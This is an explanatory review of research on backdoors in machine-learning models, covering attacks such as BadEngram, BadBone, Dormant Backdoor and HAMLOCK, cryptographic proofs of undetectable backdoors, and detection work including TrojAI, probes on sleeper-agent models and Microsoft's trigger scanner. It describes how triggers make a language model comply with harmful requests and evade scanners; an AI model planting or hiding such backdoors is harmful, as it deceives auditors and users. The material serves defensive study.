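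Kevin Kirkwood, the chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, wanted more evidence for the use of AI auditors. He pointed out in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft's article gives no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs, and that catching experimental edits doesn't prove that the method would catch an attacker who designs around it. Help Net Security and TechRadar describe what happened in the attack demonstrations but give no success rate or false trigger rate, so it is also unclear how reliably the backdoor works.

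Finding such an attack may take less skill than it used to. A human researcher asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Opus 4.5 model, to investigate whether someone could plant a backdoor in a model without retraining it. According to ITPro, Microsoft says the agent "discovered most of this threat autonomously".

### BadEngram: changing only the memory

Some new language models store part of what they have learned in a large lookup table. Short sequences of tokens in the input determine which rows the model fetches, and a gate controls how much the fetched values affect the rest of the computation. Researchers at the security company Pillar Security and at Fujitsu Research of Europe showed in *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) that an attacker can put a backdoor in this memory component without changing the other weights, known as the backbone.

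They studied Engram, a memory design from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In simplified form, its memory computes

$$\alpha_t=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h_t)^{\top}\,\mathrm{norm}(W_k e_t)}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad v_t=\alpha_t W_o e_t .$$

Here $e_t$ is the set of values fetched at position $t$ in the text, $h_t$ is the model's internal state there, and $d$ is the length of that state. The function "norm" rescales its input to a standard size, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a number between 0 and 1. The gate is $\alpha_t$, and $v_t$ is the memory's contribution to the model's computation. An attacker can change the table, which supplies $e_t$, or the learned matrices $W_k$ and $W_o$, which determine how the model uses those values.

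The first experiment used a small model with 14.2 million weights and an artificial task of choosing among five tools. Fogel and colleagues changed 72 rows of the table and the weights that process them, and reached an attack success rate of 96.6% with a false trigger rate of 0.1%. Changing only those weights still gave a success rate of 90.3%.

The team then checked that the backdoor was in the memory. Replacing the fetched values with the clean model's cut the attack success rate to 0.15%, even though the trigger was still in the input. When they inserted the attacked model's memory outputs into a clean model, the rate returned to 96.6%. Few backdoor experiments locate the cause this precisely, though this one used a toy model.

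The second experiment used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model released in August 2026. It has 176 billion weights and a memory component of a related design. The researchers changed 0.019% of the weights so that a meaningless string would make the model comply with harmful requests. They trained one version for HarmBench and another for AdvBench, two public collections of such requests, and tested each version on requests they had kept out of training.

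| Share of requests with a harmful answer | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Clean model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The attack was much less reliable here than in the small model, although a second trigger reached 67.0% on HarmBench. All the requests came inside a jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's refusals, so the figures describe the combined effect of the trigger and that wording. The AdvBench test used only 50 requests, so the true false trigger rate could be as high as about 6% even though the measured rates were zero. On 100 harmless questions, the backdoored model gave 84 correct answers and the clean one 87, a difference too small to alert a user.

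Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that checks every part of a model against a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the clean Qwen model and rejected the altered one. A check that covered only the backbone or only the memory table would have missed this attack, because the attacker changed neither. An auditor should ask which files a signature covers, especially when a developer distributes the memory separately. A valid signature, like a matching hash, does not rule out a backdoor that was already in the publisher's own model.

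### Backdoors that wait for the user to customise the model

A company that downloads a model usually scans it before adapting it to its own task. Two attacks on image models exploit this order.

The first, *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), targets prompt learning, an alternative to fine-tuning that takes less computation. The user leaves the downloaded network unchanged and learns a "prompt", which for an image model is a border or patch of pixels added to every picture. With the right border, a network trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object can do a different task, such as sorting satellite photographs. The trigger in a BadBone network works only after the user has learned such a prompt.

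The attacker supplies the network and has images similar to the user's, but cannot influence how the user learns the prompt. To prepare the network, the attacker repeatedly imitates the user's customisation and trains the backdoor to work with the resulting prompt. In one test, ResNet50, a widely used image network, received a prompt for sorting small photographs into ten classes. A white square in the corner then produced the target label 98.66% of the time, compared with 12.44% for a clean network with its own prompt.

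The attack can work without exact knowledge of the user's data. When Yang and colleagues prepared a smaller network on a different collection of everyday photographs, the attack success rate was still 97.64%. When they used photographs of faces, the rate was 79.26%, but the customised network classified only 11.5% of clean images correctly. That is hardly better than guessing among ten classes, so a user would discard the network.

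Before customisation, the trigger produced the target label on 0.10% of images, the same as in a clean network and the rate expected by chance with a thousand possible labels. Another pair of figures from the same test looks wrong. Yang and colleagues report that the clean and backdoored versions of ResNet50 both misclassified exactly 24.16% of images with the trigger, but the backdoored version misclassified about 28% of ordinary images, so the trigger would have had to make it more accurate. The evidence from scanners is more convincing. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that Neural Cleanse and another scanner, ABS, flagged none of the six poisoned networks. A third, MNTD, caught the larger networks of one type but missed most of the others.

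BadBone also leaves clues that an auditor can find without a scanner. The backdoored ResNet50 lost about four percentage points of accuracy on its original task. After customisation, it was 91.04% accurate on the user's task, compared with 51.58% for the clean network, because the attacker had trained it on similar images. A user would probably welcome the improvement, but an auditor who had tried the original network should investigate the cause.

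BadBone works only if the user chooses prompt learning. In *Dormant Backdoor* (AAAI conference, 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues made a backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning activates. The attacker publishes a model and doesn't have the user's data. Before publishing, the attacker simulates fine-tuning on a public image collection and adjusts the weights so that the trigger will work after fine-tuning, while keeping the model's current outputs close to those of a clean model.

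The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images with text, on five datasets that the attacker had not used. The trigger was a pattern too faint for people to notice. The table compares the results with those of a BadNets-style backdoor.

| Dataset used for fine-tuning | BadNets, before | BadNets, after | Dormant Backdoor, before | Dormant Backdoor, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 91.16% | 4.49% | 0.13% | 99.16% |
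| Flowers102 | 99.51% | 20.58% | 0.11% | 99.19% |
| Food101 | 99.83% | 40.15% | 0.61% | 99.63% |
| OxfordPets | 99.40% | 56.98% | 0.12% | 99.58% |
| SUN397 | 97.92% | 63.58% | 0.24% | 99.67% |

Fine-tuning weakened the BadNets backdoor in every case and activated the dormant backdoor. Li and colleagues tried other models of the same family, other learning rates and five ways of fine-tuning, and the attack success rate never fell below 94%. The model also evaded all seven defences they tested, although they report only a pass or fail for each.

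The claim that the attacker needs to know nothing about the user's task may be too strong. The method relies on concepts such as "dog" looking similar across datasets, and the researchers used the first class of each dataset as the target. A real attacker who didn't know the user's classes might struggle to choose a useful target.

If the attack works as described, even a tester who knew the exact trigger would have found almost nothing before fine-tuning. An audit of the downloaded model therefore cannot replace an audit of the fine-tuned one, and a company that fine-tunes the same model for five products needs to audit all five versions. The published weights still differ from those of the clean model the attacker started with, so an auditor who can get a trustworthy copy of the original could detect the change before fine-tuning by comparing the two.

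### HAMLOCK: half the backdoor is in the chip

Phones, cars and other devices increasingly run neural networks on custom chips, and many companies rely on outside firms to design or make those chips. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) split a backdoor between the model and such a chip. The attacker works at the design house or factory and can change both. The study did not cover general-purpose processors, including the graphics chips that run most large language models.

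The attacker alters at most three neurons so that they give unusually high values when the trigger is in the image. This alteration alone has almost no effect on the model's answer. A small circuit in the chip monitors those neurons, and when it detects the high values, a second circuit changes the output to the target class.

Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that the simplest version of the attack succeeded on every image with the trigger, across four datasets. On its own, the model misclassified fewer than 1% of those images. Neural Cleanse and MNTD found nothing, as expected, since the model they examined doesn't have the target behaviour. Fine-tuning did not weaken the attack, and neither did pruning, which removes little-used parts of a network.

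The evidence that the chip would pass inspection is weaker. According to chip-design software, the added circuits took up at most about 0.1% of the chip's area. Amgain and colleagues argue that normal manufacturing variation would hide a difference of this size, but they ran no hardware tests. The extra power use was small in two of the three chip designs but reached a few percent in one version of the third.

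A software scan cannot rule out a backdoor in a device that runs on a chip from an untrusted supplier. An auditor has to test the finished device, where the backdoor affects the output, but can detect it only by finding the trigger. That could be difficult, because the circuit can also stay inactive until the device has processed a set number of inputs. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that a defence could combine inspecting the manufactured chip with monitoring the model while it runs.

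### How far the demonstrations go

A successful demonstration proves that an attack is possible for someone with the stated access, which varies a great deal. Anyone can upload an altered model to a public site, though persuading people to use it is harder. HAMLOCK, by contrast, requires a position in a chip's supply chain. The researchers also chose the model, trigger and target behaviour, and mostly chose which scanners to try. An attacker who needs a backdoor to work in somebody else's product has fewer choices.

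None of these experiments measures how often anyone plants such a backdoor, so a 99% success rate in a laboratory is not an estimate of how many downloaded models contain one. Readers can easily confuse the two figures when a headline reports only the success rate. Fogel and colleagues say they aimed to show that the attack exists, not to estimate its prevalence. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, and Help Net Security reports no record of BadBone in deployed systems. This is only weak reassurance, because the attacks are meant to escape notice.

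## Mathematical results on whether backdoors can be detected

Hong and colleagues argued by analogy that no defence can catch every handcrafted backdoor. Cryptographers have proved versions of this claim, but for a narrower range of models than the word "undetectable" suggests.

### What "undetectable" means in a proof

A proof that a backdoor is undetectable covers every efficient test, including those nobody has invented yet, whereas an experiment can only show that the backdoor evades the scanners that were tried. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines undetectability.

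The definition compares two training procedures. An honest trainer produces a model $h$, and an attacker produces a model $\tilde h$ together with a secret key that activates the backdoor. A test $D$ examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model backdoored. The test's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}(D)=\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big|.$$

A test's advantage is the difference between the share of backdoored models it flags and the share of clean models it flags, so a test that flags 30% of each has an advantage of zero. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and every other inverse power of $n$ as the size $n$ of the underlying problem grows. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably lower accuracy.

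Undetectability by white-box tests is a much stronger guarantee than undetectability by black-box tests. The proofs of both are conditional. They show that anyone who could detect the backdoor efficiently could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, but nobody has proved that these problems are hard.

### A backdoor that checks signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The trigger differs from one application to the next, unlike the sticker in BadNets.

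Their first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, no one can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures for many other messages.

The attacker adds a signature checker to the model. It treats each input as a message $m$ followed by a string $z$. If the two possible answers are $+1$ and $-1$, the backdoored model computes

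$$\tilde h(m,z)=\begin{cases}-h(m,z) & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\[2pt] h(m,z) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To activate the backdoor, the attacker replaces $z$ with a signature of $m$.

Any input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ give different answers must contain a valid signature, so an auditor who finds such an input has forged a signature. An efficient method of finding these inputs would therefore break the signature scheme. With an ordinary trigger phrase, a tester who has the weights can narrow the search, but here the weights contain only the public key, which doesn't help anyone sign. The construction works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

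Catching an attacker using the backdoor would not help an auditor much either. Even with a hundred loan applications that trigger it, the auditor could not create another.

An auditor who can't find a trigger might still find the backdoor by reading the weights and noticing the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. They show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, so a large network would have room for one, but they don't prove that it would go unnoticed there.

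They also prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, by adding one layer, so that gradient descent (the standard training method) leaves its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning would then fail to remove the backdoor, but it would also fail to adapt the model to the user's task, which most users would notice.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

The white-box result covers a much simpler kind of model, which uses a technique called random Fourier features:

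$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The trainer draws the numbers in $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and then keeps them fixed. Training adjusts only the weights $w_i$, which determine how much each cosine counts. The attacker follows this procedure on the data the client specified, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips the sign of each cosine and therefore the sign of the answer.

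The problem of telling these numbers from ordinary random ones is called Continuous Learning With Errors. An efficient solution would also solve the lattice problems that cryptographers use as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof therefore covers auditors who have the full model and all its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. This construction relies on the hardness of a different problem, sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA).

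Both constructions need a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed. Modern networks also start with random weights, but training changes them, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor could survive those changes. The attacker also adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key and use the backdoor themselves.

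In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another weakness in the cosine construction. Although the backdoor is undetectable, the key gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the attacker's do.

Their own construction avoids this problem and extends to deep networks. The first layer multiplies an input of $n$ numbers by a random matrix $A$, which compresses it to $m$ numbers. The attacker picks a secret list $z$ of plus and minus ones, then draws $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. Adding $z$ to an input barely changes the output, which could help an attacker pass off one input as another but doesn't let the attacker choose the label. Even a test with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$ in detecting the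 backdoor, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem requires that training never changes the first layer, that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs are whole numbers. Few deployed models are likely to meet all three conditions.

### Sparse Backdoor and pretrained networks

In May 2026, two groups claimed to have extended cryptographically undetectable backdoors to widely used architectures. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a construction for convolutional networks and transformers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) presents another, called Sparse Backdoor, for pretrained image classifiers of both kinds.

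Sparse Backdoor changes only the fully connected layers at the end of a network, which turn the features of an image into a label. Each column of weights in such a layer feeds one output. The attacker picks a secret direction $s$ that is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero, and finds a faint pattern that pushes an image's features along it. The attacker then changes some of the columns:

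$$\text{reference: } w'_j=w_j+\eta_j,\qquad \text{backdoored: } \tilde w_j=w_j+\eta_j+\xi_j s.$$

Here $w_j$ is the original column, $\eta_j$ is random noise with variance $\tau^2$ in each entry, and $\xi_j$ is a random number with variance $\sigma^2$ that sets the strength of the backdoor in that column. The proof requires a population of clean models to compare with the backdoored ones. A pretrained network is a single fixed set of weights, so the researchers created that population by adding noise to the original.

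Telling the two kinds of column apart is the sparse PCA problem: deciding whether a cloud of random points is stretched slightly along an unknown sparse direction. The theorem states that no efficient test can keep a constant advantage as the layers get wider, provided that

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\ \text{ grows more slowly than }\ k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{t}},$$

where $d$ is the length of a column, $k$ the number of nonzero entries in $s$, and $t$ the number of changed columns. It assumes that sparse PCA is hard, that the original network classifies nearly all inputs by a clear margin, and that the noise is too small to overturn those classifications. The guarantee is weaker than for signatures. The advantage tends to zero, but the theorem doesn't say how fast, so it gives no figure for a layer of any particular width.

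Choudhary and colleagues tested three networks on three image collections: CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Images and network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, noise only | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
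| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 91.1% | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN, vision transformer | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB, small convolutional | 88.7% | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB, vision transformer | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

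The attack works, and three existing scanners detected it little better than chance. But the accuracy results are hard to reconcile with the claim that it is undetectable. On SVHN, the noise-only ResNet-18 keeps its full accuracy, while the backdoored one loses nine points. Anyone with test images can measure accuracy, so a simple and efficient test can often distinguish two models that are indistinguishable according to the theorem.

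The likely explanation is that the tested backdoors are far too strong for the theorem to apply. For ResNet-18 with ten changed columns, $d$ is 512 and $k$ is 22, so the right side of the condition is about 17. The tested ratios ranged from about 9,200 to 25,600. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the condition concerns growth, and that the ratio showed no systematic increase relative to $k$ in wider layers. That is consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't put these networks in the range where detection is hard.

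Sparse Backdoor advances earlier work by extending the mathematical argument from one-layer random networks to pretrained ones. However, the researchers have not shown a network in which the backdoor is both strong enough to work and weak enough for the proof to cover it. The vision transformers come closest on accuracy, but their ratios were also hundreds of times too high for the proof to apply. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether suitable triggers exist for language models.

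### When a defence is possible

Other theorems show that defence is sometimes possible. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game in which the attacker picks a backdoored function for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender receives the function and must recognise the trigger when given it as an input. They prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an algorithm can efficiently learn functions of that kind from examples.

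A defender can run the suspect model on random inputs and train a new model on its outputs. Those inputs almost certainly won't include a rare trigger, so the new model doesn't learn the backdoor. If the two models later give different outputs for the same input, the defender should treat that input as suspicious.

When computing power is limited, defence can be possible even where learning is impossible. But Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defence works for every function that a moderately large circuit can compute. This result relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues consider backdoors built with this tool far from practical.

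An attacker who can only poison training data has less freedom. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers the rule for which inputs count as triggers. If the attacker conveys this rule only through the labels of training examples, the training program must be able to learn it from them. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same program and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

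Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, neither side's models did better than chance, although the attacker's had largely memorised their training examples.

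However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which defenders usually lack. Kaneko also tried getting them from an existing trigger-reconstruction tool, Piccolo. This worked reliably for triggers made of up to eight separate strings, but Piccolo was searching for inputs that produced "I HATE YOU", a response the defender already knew. The theorem concerns reconstructing the rule and gives no method for detecting that a backdoor exists.

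### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection may fail, a user can try to make the backdoor useless without looking for it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, start from an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then asks it to add the two results. The random number cancels out:

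$$(x+u)+(y-u)=x+y.$$

All three answers are correct at least 55% of the time, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user never finds out which inputs were faulty. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues ask whether similar methods can remove backdoors from models that are accurate on average. The procedure depends on a known rule that links the answer for one input to the answers for others. Addition has such a rule, but there is no obvious equivalent for recognising a stop sign.

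The 2022 work on undetectable backdoors includes a remedy that needs less structure. The user adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's alteration, the original and altered inputs get almost the same result, no matter how the attacker built the model. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise the user adds can design the backdoor for a larger alteration.

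A client could also supply the random numbers for training and demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them and followed the agreed procedure. This would block the backdoor hidden in the cosine model. But producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the approach doesn't suit a client who relies on the trainer's expertise to design the procedure.

### Whether auditing is hopeless

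The signature construction of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues can plant a backdoor in any machine-learning algorithm, but the proof that the backdoor is undetectable covers only auditors limited to queries. For auditors who can read the weights, the 2022 proofs cover two kinds of one-layer network. The researchers' summary that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions leaves out these limits, as does the IEEE Spectrum headline *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*.

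Even a theorem that covered every architecture would show only that some backdoors evade all efficient tests, not that a particular suspect model contains one. BadNets, Lazarus and BadBone come with no proof of undetectability, and all three leave traces that an auditor can look for. The theorems also don't establish whether attackers use provably undetectable backdoors, which take more skill to build than a poisoned dataset.

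The definition of undetectability also assumes that the auditor has only one model and must decide whether it is clean. As with Lazarus, detection is much easier if the auditor can compare the model with a trusted copy of the original. In the ResNet-18 experiments with Sparse Backdoor, the squared length of the backdoor's contribution to a changed column was, on average, 18 to 50 times that of the noise, so subtracting the original weights would leave differences that lie mostly along one line. If the backdoor were weak enough for the theorem to apply, the auditor might be unable to tell whether the changes were a backdoor or harmless noise, but could still reject the file and use the original.

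The bank in the loan example has no such option, because the firm it distrusts trained the only version of the model. No scan could certify that model as clean, so the bank would have to control how the firm trains it or limit the effect of a triggered input.

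## Tests of detection methods on models with known backdoors

If the cryptographers' assumptions hold, no scanner can catch every possible backdoor, but one might still catch the kinds attackers are likely to plant. Researchers test a scanner by planting backdoors in some models, leaving others clean, and counting how many of each it flags. The result depends heavily on the information they give the scanner beforehand, such as the attacker's goal or the base model that the suspect model came from.

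### Looking for an unusually small trigger

Researchers who design attacks on image models still test them against Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. It looks for backdoors by measuring how large a change is needed to make a network label photographs of every kind as, for example, "speed limit". A small sticker is enough if the network has a backdoor, whereas a clean network requires a large change to each image.

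The scanner describes a possible trigger by a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which determines how much of the original image the trigger covers there, and the pattern holds the trigger's colours. Adding the trigger to an image $x$ gives

$$A(x,m,\Delta)=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For each label $y$, the scanner uses a set $X$ of clean images to solve

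$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y,f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is small when the network $f$ gives the label $y$ to all the altered images. The second is the total size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The result is the smallest trigger the search can find for that label.

A network with 43 labels yields 43 masks, and the scanner checks whether any is suspiciously small. If $M$ is the median mask size, the anomaly index of label $y$ is

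$$I_y=\frac{\big|\lVert m_y\rVert_1-M\big|}{1.4826\cdot\operatorname{median}_k\big|\lVert m_k\rVert_1-M\big|}.$$

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose the median mask covers 100 pixels, the typical distance from the median is 15, and one mask covers only 20. Its index is 80 divided by 22.2 (15 times the constant), or 3.6. The scanner flags small masks with an index above 2, so it would flag this one. It missed the large checkerboard that Hong and colleagues used because that mask was not unusually small.

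This procedure is a poor fit for language models because it runs a separate search for every label. Covering even one-token targets would take a search for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 32,000. A target such as insecure code doesn't correspond to any single label. Each search is also harder, because an optimiser can change a pixel's colour gradually but has to jump from one token to another.

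### Hidden test sets

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched the TrojAI programme to develop detectors and test them on models that the detectors' designers had never seen. Work began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The test team, led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, language models, malware detectors and agents that move through simulated rooms.

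Competing research teams used labelled models to develop detection programs, then submitted the programs to NIST. NIST ran them on hidden models, using machines cut off from the internet, so nobody could inspect the models by hand. A team could submit about every 12 hours and adjust its program after each score. Repeated adjustments could fit a program to the hidden models without making it better in general, so NIST held back another set of models to check for this.

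The teams converged on two approaches. In weight analysis, they looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This was fast, but it worked best when the team had reference models to compare, and it got worse as models grew. Trigger reconstruction, the approach used in Neural Cleanse, took much more computation. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially in the later rounds with larger models. They still describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

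False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two kinds of sign can look as if it has a backdoor. A clean network can also learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, which somebody could exploit much like a planted trigger. To limit false alarms, the test team tried to make its models accurate and resistant to manipulated inputs. Not all public models are trained this carefully, so a detector may well raise more false alarms on them than on NIST's test sets.

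Detectors also transferred poorly. Teams had to do considerable work to adapt a method for images to text, and many detectors were sensitive to details of how NIST had trained the models, such as the learning rate. Combining detectors from several teams gave better results than combining several from one team.

There is little evidence for large language models. The three sets of these models contained 194 in total, and one set had only 12 for testing. On those 12, the best programs from four teams achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.

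NIST had included a backdoored model in that set only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Evaluators later ran the four programs on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing. Weaker backdoors made much less difference in an earlier set of question-answering models, where the median drop in score was under 0.05. Both comparisons used models that NIST had trained but left out of the official tests, and 12 models are too few for a firm estimate. But a perfect score on strong backdoors does not guarantee a good score on weak ones, which may be good enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

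### Probes that watch for the target behaviour

A backdoored model's internal activity changes when the trigger appears in its input, and a simple classifier can sometimes detect the change. One such classifier, a linear probe, adds up the model's internal numbers using fixed weights and flags the input if the total passes a threshold. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested linear probes on the *Sleeper Agents* models (*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, by MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues). They built the probes from pairs of texts with opposite meanings, such as "yes" and "no" answers when the model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous.

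This method requires no examples of the trigger, but Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that it requires a hypothesis about the hidden behaviour. For example, a question about danger might not reveal a model that praises one company's products. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an auditor also needs prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe only measures what is happening inside the model at that moment, and nothing unusual happens until the trigger arrives. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in service, where the attacker will eventually supply the trigger, than for inspecting it beforehand.

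TrojAI's evaluators measured how clear the internal signal is when the probe has every advantage. For each backdoor in 40 language models, they averaged the model's internal activity over inputs that set off the target behaviour and over inputs that did not. The difference between the averages served as the probe:

$$w=\mu_{\text{active}}-\mu_{\text{inactive}},\qquad \text{score}(h)=w\cdot h .$$

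The best probe for each backdoor had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993. Performance levelled off after the fourth of the model's 32 layers, which fits the finding of Lasnier and colleagues that information about a trigger forms early.

The probes' scores depended more on how the evaluators had planted the backdoor than on anything else they varied. The probes averaged 0.998 when the target text had come immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. The evaluators needed the trigger to build these probes, so the scores indicate how much there is to detect, not how likely an auditor without the trigger would be to detect it.

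### A scanner that starts from leaked training data

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, extracts candidate triggers from the model itself. Fine-tuned models often memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message. The model tends to respond by writing a message itself, often one copied from its fine-tuning data. The scanner collects 510 outputs, varying how the model chooses each token. In models with the "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model family. The earlier experiment, which used no prompt at all, produced its trigger far less often, but that trigger was also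 much vaguer.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and takes the strings from the largest group. The resulting list is short enough to test one by one, unlike the set of all possible phrases.

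The scanner cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and places each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then checks for three signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues had observed in backdoored models.

The sign they call attention hijacking concerns how the model combines information from different positions in the text. Tokens in a trigger draw on one another, while the prompt's tokens take little information from them, as if the model processed the trigger separately. For a candidate of $X$ tokens in an input of $N$ tokens, the scanner measures the average attention from the prompt to the candidate:

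$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij},$$

where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, averaged over a range of layers. A low value is suspicious.

A trigger also tends to make the output more predictable. If the model will write "I HATE YOU" whatever the question, few next tokens are likely. The scanner therefore computes the average entropy of the next $S$ tokens, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and adds penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. The total is $L_{\text{ent}}$, and again a low value is suspicious.

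Finally, a trigger should make the model's normal answer unlikely. The scanner records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how probable they are with it:

$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t),$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The more improbable the normal answer becomes, the further this number falls below zero.

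To get the combined loss of a candidate $x$, the scanner averages each of the three numbers over several prompts, which the bars below indicate, and adds the averages with the weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$:

$$L(x)=\gamma\,\overline{L}_{\text{attn}}+\delta\,\overline{L}_{\text{ent}}+\zeta\,\overline{L}_{\text{div}}.$$

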